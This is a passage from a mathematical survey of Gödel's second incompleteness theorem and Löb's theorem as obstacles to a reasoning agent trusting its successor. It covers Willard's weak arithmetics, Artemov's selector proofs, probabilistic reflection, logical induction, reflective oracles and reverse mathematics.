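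Detlefsen has argued over several decades about whether the three conditions belong to the idea of provability or are only one convenient way to formalize it. The second condition seems essential for anyone who wants to rely on a theory. People and machines combine theorems to get new ones, and a notion of proof that doesn't allow this doesn't describe what they rely on. Giving up the third condition gains little because Robert Jeroslow, as Grobner notes, proved a version of Gödel's theorem that doesn't need it, using a slightly modified consistency sentence.

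### Theories with less arithmetic

From the 1990s on, Dan Willard constructed theories that prove their own consistency with the ordinary notion of proof. He made this possible by weakening their arithmetic. Their basic operations include subtraction and division, which never give a result larger than the numbers they start from. The theories can express "x times y is z" and prove particular cases, but they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product.

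Multiplication matters because it produces large numbers quickly. Starting with 2 and squaring n times gives 2^(2^n). Gödel's argument requires a theory to prove facts about proofs built from other proofs, and the combined proofs have far larger codes. A theory that cannot prove that such large numbers exist cannot reproduce the argument.

Each of Willard's theories has an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from the theory's axioms, including this one, so the theory can prove its own consistency in one line. Adding such an axiom to PA would make it inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem. The difficult part of Willard's work was to show, from outside the theories, that his weaker ones remain consistent.

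Willard's theories can still contain a good deal of mathematics, including suitably rephrased versions of all the universal equations that PA proves. But they cannot prove many ordinary existence claims. For example, an engineer who shows that a search takes at most n² steps assumes that n² exists for every n, which these theories cannot prove. Some versions prove that every two numbers have a sum, but their consistency statements cover only proofs in a restricted style that does not use lemmas.

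In these theories, it is also harder to get from consistency to trust. The four-step argument about Hilbert's program derived reflection for universal equations from Con(T). It relied on T to convert any failed calculation into a proof, and the code of that proof can be much larger than the numbers in the calculation. An agent that uses one of Willard's theories can prove the theory's consistency, but it cannot simply repeat the four-step argument to conclude that its successor's proofs of safety are correct.

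### A scheme in place of a sentence

Sergei Artemov has argued since 2019 that PA, with its full arithmetic and the ordinary notion of proof, proves its own consistency. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he objects to expressing consistency as a single sentence. Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1". Con(PA) is the sentence "for all x, C(x)". He proposes to express consistency by the infinite scheme C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on.

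If PA is consistent, it proves each sentence in the scheme by calculation. The theory described earlier, which adds the denial of Con(PA) to PA, is then consistent and also proves every C(n). Any structure that satisfies this theory contains "non-standard" numbers, which are larger than all of 0, 1, 2, ... but obey PA's axioms. One of them satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1", but it doesn't code an actual proof, because actual proofs are finite. Artemov concludes that Con(PA) says more than that PA is consistent, since it also has to hold of the non-standard numbers. He calls it a "strengthening fallacy" to infer from Gödel's theorem that PA cannot prove its consistency.

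Proving infinitely many sentences in PA has no obvious meaning, so Artemov defines it as giving a selector proof, which has two parts. The selector is a primitive recursive function s such that s(n) is a PA proof of the nth sentence. The verifier is a single PA proof that s succeeds for every n. The verifier must be a proof in PA because any other argument that PA proves each sentence might use methods that go beyond PA.

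Artemov says that mathematicians already reason this way. They say that PA proves complete induction, the principle that if a property holds of each number whenever it holds of all smaller numbers, then it holds of every number. But no single sentence of PA states this for all properties. The textbook proof shows how to derive the principle for any given formula, and it is easy to see that the method always works.

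The computer scientist Moshe Vardi suggested another example in 2021, a theory that combines all the finite stages of a sequence. The sequence starts with PA, and each later stage adds the consistency of the previous stage as an axiom. Any proof in the combined theory uses finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some stage, whose consistency is an axiom of the next. The combined theory can therefore show, for any given proof, that it does not end in 0 = 1. Artemov accepts this as a selector proof of consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the combined theory still cannot prove the single sentence that expresses its own consistency, unless it is inconsistent.

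### How the selector works

An obvious argument for PA's consistency is that its axioms are true, its rules lead from truths to truths, and 0 = 1 is false. PA cannot carry out this argument because no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, as Alfred Tarski showed. But for each n, PA can define truth for sentences with at most n alternating blocks of quantifiers, using a formula Tr_n. Each formula builds on the previous one. For example, a sentence that begins with "there is an x" is true if the rest of it is true for some number x, and the previous formula covers the rest.

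Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, gives the construction in the following form. Suppose someone supplies a PA proof D.

1. Compute a number n large enough for Tr_n to cover every formula in D.
2. Write out Tr_n. For each formula A that it covers, PA proves that Tr_n applies to A exactly when A holds.
3. Prove in PA that Tr_n applies to each axiom in D and that the rules of inference preserve this.
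4. Conclude that Tr_n applies to every line of D.
5. Prove in PA that Tr_n does not apply to 0 = 1.
6. Conclude that D is not a proof of 0 = 1.

A computer can carry out all of this, and PA can verify that the procedure always produces a correct PA proof. So PA proves that, for every x, s(x) codes a PA proof of C(x).

Getting from this result to C(n) for a particular n takes one more step. For any particular number m, PA proves "if m codes a PA proof of P, then P". If m does code such a proof, PA proves P and therefore the whole implication. If m does not, PA can show this by calculation, and the implication holds because its first half is false. Gödel noticed this in 1938. This is why a parent can use a successor's proof once the parent has checked it. But the argument works for one given number at a time, so PA cannot use it to get from the statement about s to Con(PA).

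### A selector that works too easily

Artemov himself describes a much simpler selector. Given a number x, it checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the calculation that shows this. If so, it derives "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1" from that proof, since anything follows from a contradiction. PA easily proves that this selector always succeeds.

Artemov accepts this as a proof of the scheme but not as a proof of consistency. If PA were inconsistent, the selector would take a real contradiction and return what he calls a "fake proof" that it wasn't one. He therefore requires an ordinary mathematical argument that PA is consistent, as well as a formal version of that argument in PA. He thinks the argument by partial truth definitions meets this requirement.

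This makes the result depend on an informal judgement about which selectors are genuine. Artemov replies that defenders of the usual view also rely on such a judgement when they dismiss Rosser's sentence and accept Con(PA). His reply is partly fair, but the three conditions on □ give logicians a formal reason to prefer the ordinary notion of provability. The sentences PA proves about Artemov's selector and the simple selector have the same form, so their form doesn't distinguish the two selectors.

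Grobner states the difference more exactly. His version of the better selector extracts the finite list of axioms that D uses, produces a PA proof that those axioms are consistent, and derives from this that D does not end in 0 = 1. It relies on Andrzej Mostowski's theorem that PA proves the consistency of each of its finite parts. Grobner shows the same method works for ZF and its extensions.

He distinguishes two kinds of uniformity. In the first, a single procedure produces a separate proof for every case. In the second, the theory proves one sentence that covers all cases. Gödel's theorem rules out only the second. Grobner adds that selector proofs do not give the reflection principle □P → P.

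### What selector proofs can reach

*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) shows how much a selector proof of consistency establishes. Suppose F(x) is a property that a calculation can decide. Then a theory T has a selector proof of the scheme F(0), F(1), ... exactly when T proves Con(T) → "for all x, F(x)". To get a selector from that implication, one calculates whether F(x) holds. If it does, the calculation gives a proof. If it doesn't, T is inconsistent and so proves F(x) anyway.

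In particular, T can give a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(W), as Aleksandar Ignjatović had found in 1994. When T and W are both PA, this condition is met trivially, because PA proves Con(PA) → Con(PA). By this measure, the existence of a selector proof of PA's consistency shows only that PA is consistent if it is consistent.

The condition also limits the method. PA has no selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each noticed in 2019. PRA has no selector proof that PA is consistent, because PRA does not prove Con(PRA) → Con(PA). Hilbert wanted to prove the consistency of a strong theory in a weak one, and selector proofs do not do that for PA and PRA, although Artemov presents his result as a vindication of Hilbert's consistency program.

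Selector proofs do reach some interesting statements that PA cannot prove as single sentences, such as Goodstein's theorem and the general result about the hydra game. PA proves each case of these statements and can also prove that it has a proof for every case. Gadsby measures the gain with infinite proof trees, in which one may infer "for all x, A(x)" from separate proofs of A(0), A(1) and so on. An ordinary PA theorem corresponds to a tree whose height PA can verify to be some ordinal below epsilon-zero, while the tree for a scheme with a selector proof may have height epsilon-zero.

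Gadsby also explains when a selector proof can be turned into an ordinary one. He calls a selector proof compact if all the proofs it produces use axioms from one finite list. PA can prove reflection for any finite list of its own axioms, so it can turn a compact selector proof of F(0), F(1), ... into a proof of "for all x, F(x)". Artemov's selector is not compact, because the truth definitions need induction on more and more complicated formulas as n grows. In *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) concludes that Gödel's second theorem rules out only compact proofs of consistency. That is correct, but it restates the fact that PA does not prove Con(PA), because every ordinary proof of a general statement yields a compact selector proof and vice versa.

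### Is it a proof of consistency?

The dispute began as soon as Artemov circulated his first version. In *Forward*, a post to a mailing list for logicians, Chow (2019) compared that version with Detlefsen's earlier case against the usual reading of Gödel. Detlefsen's case had relied heavily on Rosser's notion of proof, and it had not convinced Chow.

Heck raised a more specific objection. A theory T is "Artemov-consistent" if, for every n, T proves that n does not code a T proof of 0 = 1. A fragment of PA with limited induction proves that every theory containing some basic arithmetic is Artemov-consistent, even an inconsistent one such as PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. Heck concluded that Artemov consistency, like Rosser's notion, is too weak to be of much interest.

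Artemov replied that this was a misunderstanding, because his paper had discussed that notion only to contrast it with his real proposal. Heck answered that Artemov's proof for the real proposal was simply an informal proof of the weaker notion, and that a weak theory of arithmetic could formalize it.

Artemov's later work does not remove the difficulty, because even the better selector exists for an inconsistent theory. He extends his construction to every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, which includes PA with 0 = 1 added. This theory proves that Tr_n applies to all its axioms, including 0 = 1, and also that Tr_n does not apply to 0 = 1. The selector produces a proof for every input, and PA verifies that it does.

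Artemov can answer that the informal argument fails for this theory because one of its axioms is false. He says that the informal argument is indispensable and that the formal version only checks which assumptions the informal one uses. But then the informal argument provides all the assurance, and it persuades only people who already accept PA's axioms. He grants that the value of such a proof depends on how much we already trust the theory.

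The argument about non-standard numbers is also less persuasive than it seems. When someone uses PA to reason about the ordinary numbers, "for all x" means all the ordinary numbers, so Con(PA) means exactly that no PA proof ends in 0 = 1. Non-standard numbers explain why PA fails to prove this sentence, but they don't change its meaning. If they did, the formal version of Goldbach's conjecture would also mean more than the conjecture. Artemov would need to either accept that conclusion for all universal statements or give a reason to treat consistency differently.

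Selector proofs are still useful to study. In 2020, Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov used one to show that if PA is consistent, then so is PA plus a weakened consistency statement called slow consistency. Gadsby, who takes no side on whether Artemov has proved PA consistent, suggests using the method to prove more relative consistency results of this kind.

### Does it remove a barrier to self-verifying machines?

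Artemov claims that his result removes "perceived logical barriers" to automated theorem provers and AI systems that verify themselves. He argues that a formal system can certify that its actual derivations are consistent, so the real difficulties are engineering and alignment. He makes a related argument about software verification. If we prove in PA that a program behaves correctly on every input, we must also assume that PA is consistent to conclude that the program really does. Artemov argues that we can now drop this assumption because PA proves its own consistency.

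The second claim doesn't hold, because the same construction would let us drop the assumption for PA with 0 = 1 added, which proves that every program is correct.

Artemov does not apply his result to an agent that builds a successor, but we can test it on the earlier laboratory example. If both agents act on proofs in PA, the parent has to prove in advance that the successor will never find a PA proof that wrecking the laboratory is safe.

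1. With a selector, the parent can prove in PA that, for every number d, PA proves "d does not code a proof that wrecking the laboratory is safe".
2. The parent needs the statement that no number d codes such a proof.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, it has to assume that what PA proves about each d is true. This is reflection for PA, which by Löb's theorem the parent cannot prove in the cases where it needs it.

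The selector thus leaves the parent in the same position as before, because approval in advance requires one statement about every d, and the selector only supplies a proof for each given d.

The selector doesn't help once the successor has found a proof, because the parent can then check that proof directly, which Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent.

### Changing what the agent has to prove

Some proposals for reasoning agents change the logic so that one of the premises of Löb's theorem no longer holds. In 2013 Nik Weaver proposed extending PA with a predicate A(P), meaning "P is assertible". The extended theory can show that whatever it proves is assertible, or □P → A(P), which is a way of verifying its own soundness. The hypothesis of Löb's theorem is instead □P → P.

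However, the theory cannot also prove A(P) → P for every P. If it could, the two statements together would give □P → P, and by Löb's theorem the theory would prove every sentence. An agent that uses such a theory can learn that a successor's action is assertibly safe without being able to conclude that it is safe.

The agent's designers could let it act whenever it is assertible that an action is safe. But if its successor follows the same rule, the agent learns only that it is assertible that the successor's action is assertibly safe. Write A(P) for "P is assertible." If the theory could always reduce A(A(P)) to A(P), it would prove □A(P) → A(P) for every P, and Löb's theorem would then give A(P) for every P. Every action, however harmful, would count as assertibly safe. The theory therefore cannot always reduce A(A(P)) to A(P).

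Another approach is to let □ mean that an agent knows or believes something, and to weaken the three conditions on it. Seth Ahrenbach takes this approach in his logics for reflective agents (2024). The conditions are facts about provability in PA, so logicians cannot weaken them there, but they can choose different rules for belief.

Which condition to drop depends on how much the agent should trust itself. Suppose it accepts □P → P for every sentence P and meets the first condition, that whenever it proves a sentence, it can also prove that it believes that sentence. Let G be a sentence equivalent to ¬□G.

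1. The agent proves □G → G, by self-trust.
2. Since G is equivalent to ¬□G, it proves □G → ¬□G, and therefore ¬□G.
3. It proves G, which is equivalent to ¬□G.
4. By the first condition, it proves □G, which contradicts step 2.

This argument uses neither the second condition nor the third, so dropping those doesn't help an agent that wants complete self-trust. Such an agent has to give up either the first condition, or the ability to form sentences like G, or some part of classical logic. Without the first condition, the agent may prove something without being able to prove that it believes it, which is a strange limitation for a machine that can inspect its own records.

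An agent that wants only a weaker guarantee, such as assurance that it will never believe 0 = 1, may be able to keep the first two conditions and drop the third. This blocks the step from □L to □□L in the proof of Löb's theorem. But then the agent may learn that its successor believes P without being able to conclude that the successor believes that it believes P. The agent might need that conclusion to predict how the successor will reason about its own successors.

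## Does an agent that reasons with probabilities escape the limit?

An agent with degrees of belief can weaken the third condition, □P → □□P, slightly instead of dropping it. Suppose the agent gives P a probability of at least 96%. It may be unable to determine that probability exactly but still be certain that it is at least 95%. This small loss of precision blocks the proof of Löb's theorem.

### Where the proof of Löb's theorem stops

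Let Pr(Q) be the probability that the agent gives to Q, and assume that the agent's theory has a symbol for Pr, so the agent can reason about its own probabilities. Under a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, if the agent proves "if Pr(Q) is at least 90%, then Q", then it proves Q. An online post from 2013 contains an attempt to adapt the usual proof. The adapted proof needs a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if Pr(L) is at least 95%, then Q".

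1. Suppose that Pr(L) is at least 96%.
2. By the weakened third condition, the agent is practically certain that Pr(L) is at least 95%.
3. L and "Pr(L) is at least 95%" together imply Q, so Pr(Q) is at least a little under 96%, which is more than 90%.
4. By the hypothesis, Q holds.

The agent has now proved "if Pr(L) is at least 96%, then Q". The ordinary proof would conclude L at this point. But L also covers the cases where Pr(L) is between 95% and 96%, and the agent hasn't proved anything about those. Moving the two numbers closer together doesn't help, because step 2 always needs some gap between them.

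The proof fails, and a counterexample shows that the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem is false. Let Q be 0 = 1. The agent proves 0 ≠ 1, so it can prove that Pr(0 ≠ 1) is at least 99%. If it also knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that Pr(0 = 1) is at most 1%. It can then prove "if Pr(0 = 1) is at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because it can prove that the first half is false. If this version of Löb's theorem held, the agent would prove 0 = 1.

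This argument does not work for provability in PA, because it would require Con(PA). It works for the probabilistic agent because its designers have assumed that its probabilities add up correctly, which is a kind of consistency. In the laboratory example, an agent that can refute "wrecking the laboratory is safe" can also prove that a successor with the same probabilities will give that sentence a probability near 0. All this assumes that some assignment of probabilities has the required properties.

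### A probability that describes itself

In "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that one exists. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), which announced the result, calls it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem about defining truth.

Their assignment is coherent, meaning that it gives probability 1 to every theorem of a base theory and that the probabilities of incompatible sentences add. It also satisfies a reflection scheme: for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b, if a < Pr(A) < b, then the sentence "a < Pr(A) < b" has probability 1. The agent thus knows each of its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly.

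A sentence G that is provably equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1" shows why the agent can't know its own probabilities exactly. Suppose first that it did.

- If Pr(G) were less than 1, the agent would be certain of this, and therefore certain of G. Then Pr(G) would be 1.
- If Pr(G) were 1, the agent would be certain that it was 1, and therefore certain that G was false. Then Pr(G) would be 0.

Both cases are contradictory, so no coherent agent has exact self-knowledge. Under the reflection scheme, the first case is still contradictory, because some rational number lies between Pr(G) and 1, so Pr(G) must be 1. But the scheme makes the agent certain only that Pr(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on. None of these conflicts with "Pr(G) < 1", so the contradiction disappears.

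The agent is therefore certain of a false sentence, because G is false when its probability is 1. It is also certain of each sentence "Pr(G) > 0.9", "Pr(G) > 0.99" and so on, but gives probability 0 to the sentence that all of them hold, because together they imply that Pr(G) is at least 1, which contradicts G. Similarly, if PA is consistent, it proves for each particular number that the number does not encode a proof of a contradiction, but it cannot prove Con(PA), which states this for all numbers.

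To show that such an assignment exists, start with any coherent assignment P. Call another coherent assignment a description of P if it gives probability 1 to "a < Pr(A) < b" whenever P(A) really lies between a and b. Every P has a description, because one can interpret the symbol Pr as standing for P's actual values. The description may differ from P, though, and then it describes P and not itself. We want a P that is one of its own descriptions. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem supplies one if two conditions hold:

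- Any mixture of two descriptions of P is also a description of P. This is clear, because both give probability 1 to the required sentences.
- If a sequence of assignments approaches P, and their descriptions approach some P′, then P′ is a description of P. This holds because the inequalities are strict: if P(A) lies strictly between a and b, the values that approach it eventually do too.

If descriptions had to give exact values, the second condition could fail, since a sequence of probabilities can approach 1 without ever reaching it.

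The theorem gives no method for finding the assignment, and no program can compute it even to within a quarter. For any program that outputs an estimate for every sentence, there is a sentence H that is provably equivalent to "the program's estimate for H is below one half". The base theory can prove what the program outputs. If the estimate is below one half, the theory proves H, so the assignment gives H probability 1 and the estimate is off by more than a half. If the estimate is one half or more, the theory refutes H, so the assignment gives H probability 0 and the estimate is off by at least a half.

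Yudkowsky wrote in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the Löbian obstacle remains until someone has a computable version of the theory and has worked through the case of a self-modifying agent that uses it. The theory also doesn't match the original problem, because an agent with these probabilities is already certain of every theorem and so has no mathematical reason to build a successor that can search for more proofs.

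### Prices for unproved sentences

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) study a reasoner that must give sensible probabilities to sentences before their proofs appear. A slow deductive process outputs more theorems each day. On day n, for example, it might output every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters.

They treat these probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner must buy and sell at the prices it sets. If it priced 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Once the sentence was proved, the trader would gain 50 cents a day without limit, having risked only a fixed amount before the proof.

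We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values have a fixed lower bound but no upper bound over time. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that cannot be exploited by any trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time. *Logical Induction* proves that one exists for every deductive process.

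A trader can profit even from sentences that nobody ever settles. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. Someone who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents pays $5. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment of truth values.

Self-reference is a problem for this market too. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's strategy to vary continuously with the prices. A trader who buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there. Traders can react to prices only with limited precision, much as the agent in the 2013 paper knows its own probabilities only approximately.

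### Confidence in consistency, up to a bound

A logical inductor can learn to anticipate proofs. Suppose a sequence of theorems is easy to write down, even if the theorems are hard to prove. If the price of the nth theorem on day n kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect the dollar, making at least 5 cents each time. No trader can exploit the market, and the same argument works for any fixed price below $1, so these prices must approach $1.

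This applies to consistency. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, let C_n be the sentence "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with f(n) or fewer symbols". If PA is consistent, each C_n is true, and PA can prove it by checking every proof up to that length. The check may take longer than the age of the universe, but C_n is quick to write down because it requires only the program for f, not its output. So the price of C_n on day n approaches $1.

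The same argument works for ZFC. PA can check any individual ZFC proof, so if ZFC is consistent, an inductor given only theorems of PA will become confident that ZFC has no contradiction of length f(n) or less.

By contrast, if PA is consistent, the price of Con(PA) itself converges to a value strictly below $1. Suppose a trader buys a share of ¬Con(PA) for at most 50 cents when its price falls below 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents when it falls below 25, and so on, spending at most $1 in total. PA never refutes ¬Con(PA), so on every day some assignment that fits the published theorems makes all these shares pay out. If the price fell towards zero, the trader would collect more and more shares, and their possible value would grow without limit. That would exploit the market, so the price of ¬Con(PA) must stay above some positive amount.

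The two results are compatible because the inductor must allow for the non-standard numbers described earlier. It assigns some probability to there being a contradiction longer than any bound it ever considers. A parent deciding about a successor may not need to exclude that case. If the successor will only read proofs of up to f(n) symbols, C_n is enough to rule out a contradiction among them. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent the parent from being nearly certain of C_n long before anyone could check it.

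A designer could push the price of Con(PA) to $1 by publishing it as a theorem. But that would produce an inductor for PA + Con(PA), whose price for that theory's consistency sentence would stay below $1. A different algorithm would not easily avoid the problem either. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that confidence in a universal statement should approach certainty as one confirms all its instances. According to *Logical Induction*, Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable process can approach beliefs that have this property, satisfy a weak form of coherence, and avoid extreme probabilities for sentences that nobody can prove or refute.

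### Trust in later beliefs

The price an inductor gives a sentence today is approximately the price it expects to give that sentence on a given later day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the paper, shows by example that this is weaker than trust in its later beliefs. Suppose a sentence's price today is 50 cents. The reasoner thinks there is a 50% chance that the sentence is true and its later price will be zero, and a 50% chance that it is false and its later price will be $1. The expected later price is 50 cents, which matches today's price, but the reasoner expects its later beliefs to be exactly wrong.

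The self-trust theorem rules this out in the long run. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that its later price for a sentence will be above 90 cents, it gives the sentence a probability of at least 90%. This resembles the reflection principle □P → P, with a high later probability in place of a proof. The theorem covers sentences the inductor cannot yet evaluate, so the inductor can rely on the results of reasoning it has not yet done.

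The exact statement replaces "above 90 cents" with a weight that is 0 if the later price is 90 cents or less, 1 if it is 91 cents or more, and rises linearly in between. If the weight is counted as 0 whenever the sentence is false, its expected value today is at least 90% of the weight's ordinary expected value, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as the days pass. The one-cent band can be replaced by a band of any positive width.

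A sharp threshold would fail for a sentence that is true exactly when its later price is below 50 cents. If we suppose that the later price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is certainly false, so it would be wrong to give it a probability of 50%. A sliding weight avoids this problem because the later price settles very close to 50 cents, where the weight is nearly zero.

### The cost, and the step from belief to action

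Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It sets each day's prices by combining a growing list of traders into one and searching for prices at which the combined trader would gain almost nothing. No logical inductor can compute its prices in polynomial time. If one could, a trader could run the same program, find the exact price of the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents", and bet on the winning side. The trader would wait for each bet to pay out before placing the next, and would make at least 50 cents every time.

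The theorems also describe what happens eventually, with poor bounds on how long it takes. If an inductor's prices on the first million days are replaced with arbitrary numbers, the result is still a logical inductor. A parent that must decide on a particular day whether to build a successor therefore gets no assurance from the theorems about that decision, whereas a proof would be equally good on any day. This lack of assurance is a serious weakness if the decision is irreversible.

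This kind of self-trust also applies only to the same process at a later date, and a successor may be a different program. An inductor can learn to rely on another program from its record. *Logical Induction* compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to begin believing the rest. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, also suggests logical induction for an agent that needs degrees of confidence about what an unfamiliar program will do before it has a proof. But a record takes time to build up, and a successor that doesn't exist yet has none.

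Finally, an inductor only assigns probabilities and does not choose which questions to think about or which action to take. To choose well, an agent has to ask what would happen if it took an action that it will reject. If its program is deterministic, this means asking what would follow from a false mathematical statement. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear how well their algorithm handles such questions. The 2025 tiling theorems of Demski, Hsia and Rapoport directly address how an agent chooses a successor.

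### Worlds that contain agents like oneself

A related problem arises even when trust isn't required. An agent that predicts its surroundings may have to predict other agents that are as powerful as itself and are also predicting it. If an agent must be more powerful than whatever it models, two equally powerful agents cannot model each other.

In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano proposed reflective oracles as a solution. A reflective oracle is an idealized device that answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether it outputs 1 more than half the time and then do the opposite. If the oracle answers yes and no equally often, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time,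 so neither answer is wrong. Agents with access to such an oracle can treat one another as ordinary parts of the world, but no program can compute the oracle's answers.

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues returned to the problem in 2025 with a theory of embedded universal prediction. Their agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, and so learn about themselves as part of the world. This helps them reason about other agents that run similar algorithms. Both proposals explain how an agent could form consistent expectations about its equals, but that alone does not give a parent grounds for approving a successor.

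### Could heuristic arguments support self-trust?

Mathematicians often believe a conjecture because of an argument that falls short of a proof. A random number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes below N, and so infinitely many pairs. Such an estimate can change when someone notices a connection between the two statements. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

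Christiano, Neyman and Xu ask in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) whether a program could evaluate arguments of this kind. Their "heuristic estimator" would take a statement and a set of arguments and return a best guess, which further arguments could revise. It should give such arguments due weight immediately, whereas a logical inductor would accept them only after they had led to good predictions.

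They also ask what it would mean for an estimator to trust itself. Suppose someone proves to the estimator that a good argument for X exists, without showing it the argument. A self-trusting estimator would raise its estimate for X straight away. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out. The estimator would treat the argument's existence as a reason to believe X, without giving a high probability to the implication "if there is a good argument for X, then X", and it could withdraw the belief later.

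If this works, an estimator that accepts ZFC might be able to argue that ZFC is consistent:

1. ZFC proves that every finite set of its own axioms has a proof of consistency in ZFC.
2. The estimator takes the existence of these proofs as a reason to believe that each finite set is almost surely consistent.
3. There are only countably many finite sets of axioms, so it concludes that all of them are almost surely consistent. Any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so ZFC is almost surely consistent.

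The first step uses the same kind of fact as Artemov's selector, and the second is the proposed self-trust. The third is less secure than it looks, because the agent in the 2013 theory was certain of each lower bound on Pr(G) but gave probability 0 to the claim that they all hold. The estimator starts with more information than that agent, since it knows the general fact that a proof exists for every finite set. But it would still need a rule for getting from near-certainty about each set to near-certainty about all of them, and the rule would have to work even for sentences like G.

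A heuristic argument also suggests that ZFC is inconsistent. ZFC has infinitely many proofs, and if each had some independent chance of ending in a contradiction, one of them almost surely would. To find ZFC probably consistent, an estimator would have to detect something in the structure of the axioms that outweighs this argument. Christiano and colleagues label the whole discussion speculation and advise most readers to skip it. They want an estimator to have six basic properties, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and they knew of none that had all six.

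## How much can be done with the assumptions one already trusts?

In reverse mathematics, a branch of logic, logicians work out which axioms a theorem needs. Someone who trusts only a weak theory can use those results to see which theorems can be proved in that theory and which require a further assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024), the subject began with a talk Harvey Friedman gave in Vancouver in 1974. Stephen Simpson and his students then applied Friedman's method to hundreds of theorems.

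An ordinary proof shows that certain axioms are sufficient for a theorem. To show that they are also necessary, one assumes the theorem and derives the axioms from it. Euclid's parallel postulate is an old example. Given his other postulates, it implies the Pythagorean theorem and is implied by it. Such a derivation has to take place in a base theory that doesn't already prove the theorem, because a theory that proved both the theorem and the axioms would prove them equivalent whether or not the theorem needed those axioms.

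### The five main systems

Reverse mathematics uses second-order arithmetic, whose variables stand for natural numbers and for sets of natural numbers. This language covers more mathematics than that suggests, because sets of numbers can represent other objects. A pair of numbers can be coded as a single number, so a set of numbers can represent a function. A set can also represent a real number by coding a sequence of fractions that approach it.

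Five systems account for most of the results. They differ mainly in which sets of numbers their axioms supply.

| System | Sets that its axioms supply | A theorem |
|---|---|---|
| RCA0 (recursive comprehension) | Sets whose membership a program can decide, perhaps by consulting sets one already has | A continuous function that is negative at 0 and positive at 1 is zero somewhere in between |
| WKL0 (weak König's lemma) | An infinite path through every infinite tree of 0s and 1s | If a sequence of open intervals covers the interval from 0 to 1, finitely many of them already cover it |
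| ACA0 (arithmetical comprehension) | Every set definable by a formula whose quantifiers range only over numbers | Every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence |
| ATR0 (arithmetical transfinite recursion) | Sets built by repeating such a definition along any countable well-ordering | Of any two countable well-orderings, one matches the other or an initial part of it |
| Π¹₁-CA0 (Π¹₁ comprehension) | Every set definable by "for all sets X" followed by a formula that quantifies only over numbers | Every closed set of real numbers is the union of a countable set and a closed set without isolated points |

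Each system proves everything that the one above it proves, and more. RCA0, the base theory, proves the theorem in the first row. For each of the other four rows, it proves that the theorem is equivalent to the system's main axiom. RCA0 allows induction only for formulas of the form "there is an m with R(m, n)", where a calculation can decide R. It uses classical logic, so it isn't a constructive theory, and its proof of that first theorem relies on the law of excluded middle.

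A collection of finite strings of 0s and 1s is a tree if, whenever it contains a string, it also contains every shorter string with which that string begins. Weak König's lemma states that every tree with infinitely many strings has an infinite path, which is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s whose finite beginnings all belong to the tree. If infinitely many strings in the tree begin with a given string, then adding a 0 or a 1 to that string gives a longer one with the same property, but a program cannot always tell which digit works. Stephen Kleene constructed a computable infinite tree with no computable infinite path.

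The theorem about intervals shows how mathematicians use the lemma. Let a string of 0s and 1s describe a piece of the interval from 0 to 1, with 0 for "take the left half" and 1 for "take the right half". Suppose that no finite number of the open intervals covers the whole interval from 0 to 1. Put a string of length n in the tree if the first n open intervals don't cover its piece. The tree is infinite, so by the lemma it has an infinite path, whose pieces shrink to a single point. Some open interval in the sequence contains that point, and therefore contains every small enough piece on the path. When n is large enough, that open interval is one of the first n and covers the path's piece at length n. This contradicts the rule for putting strings in the tree.

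Some theorems are not equivalent to any of the five systems. One example is Ramsey's theorem for pairs, which states that if we colour every pair of natural numbers red or blue, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. WKL0 does not prove this theorem, and over RCA0 the theorem implies neither weak König's lemma nor arithmetical comprehension.

### Deriving an axiom from a theorem

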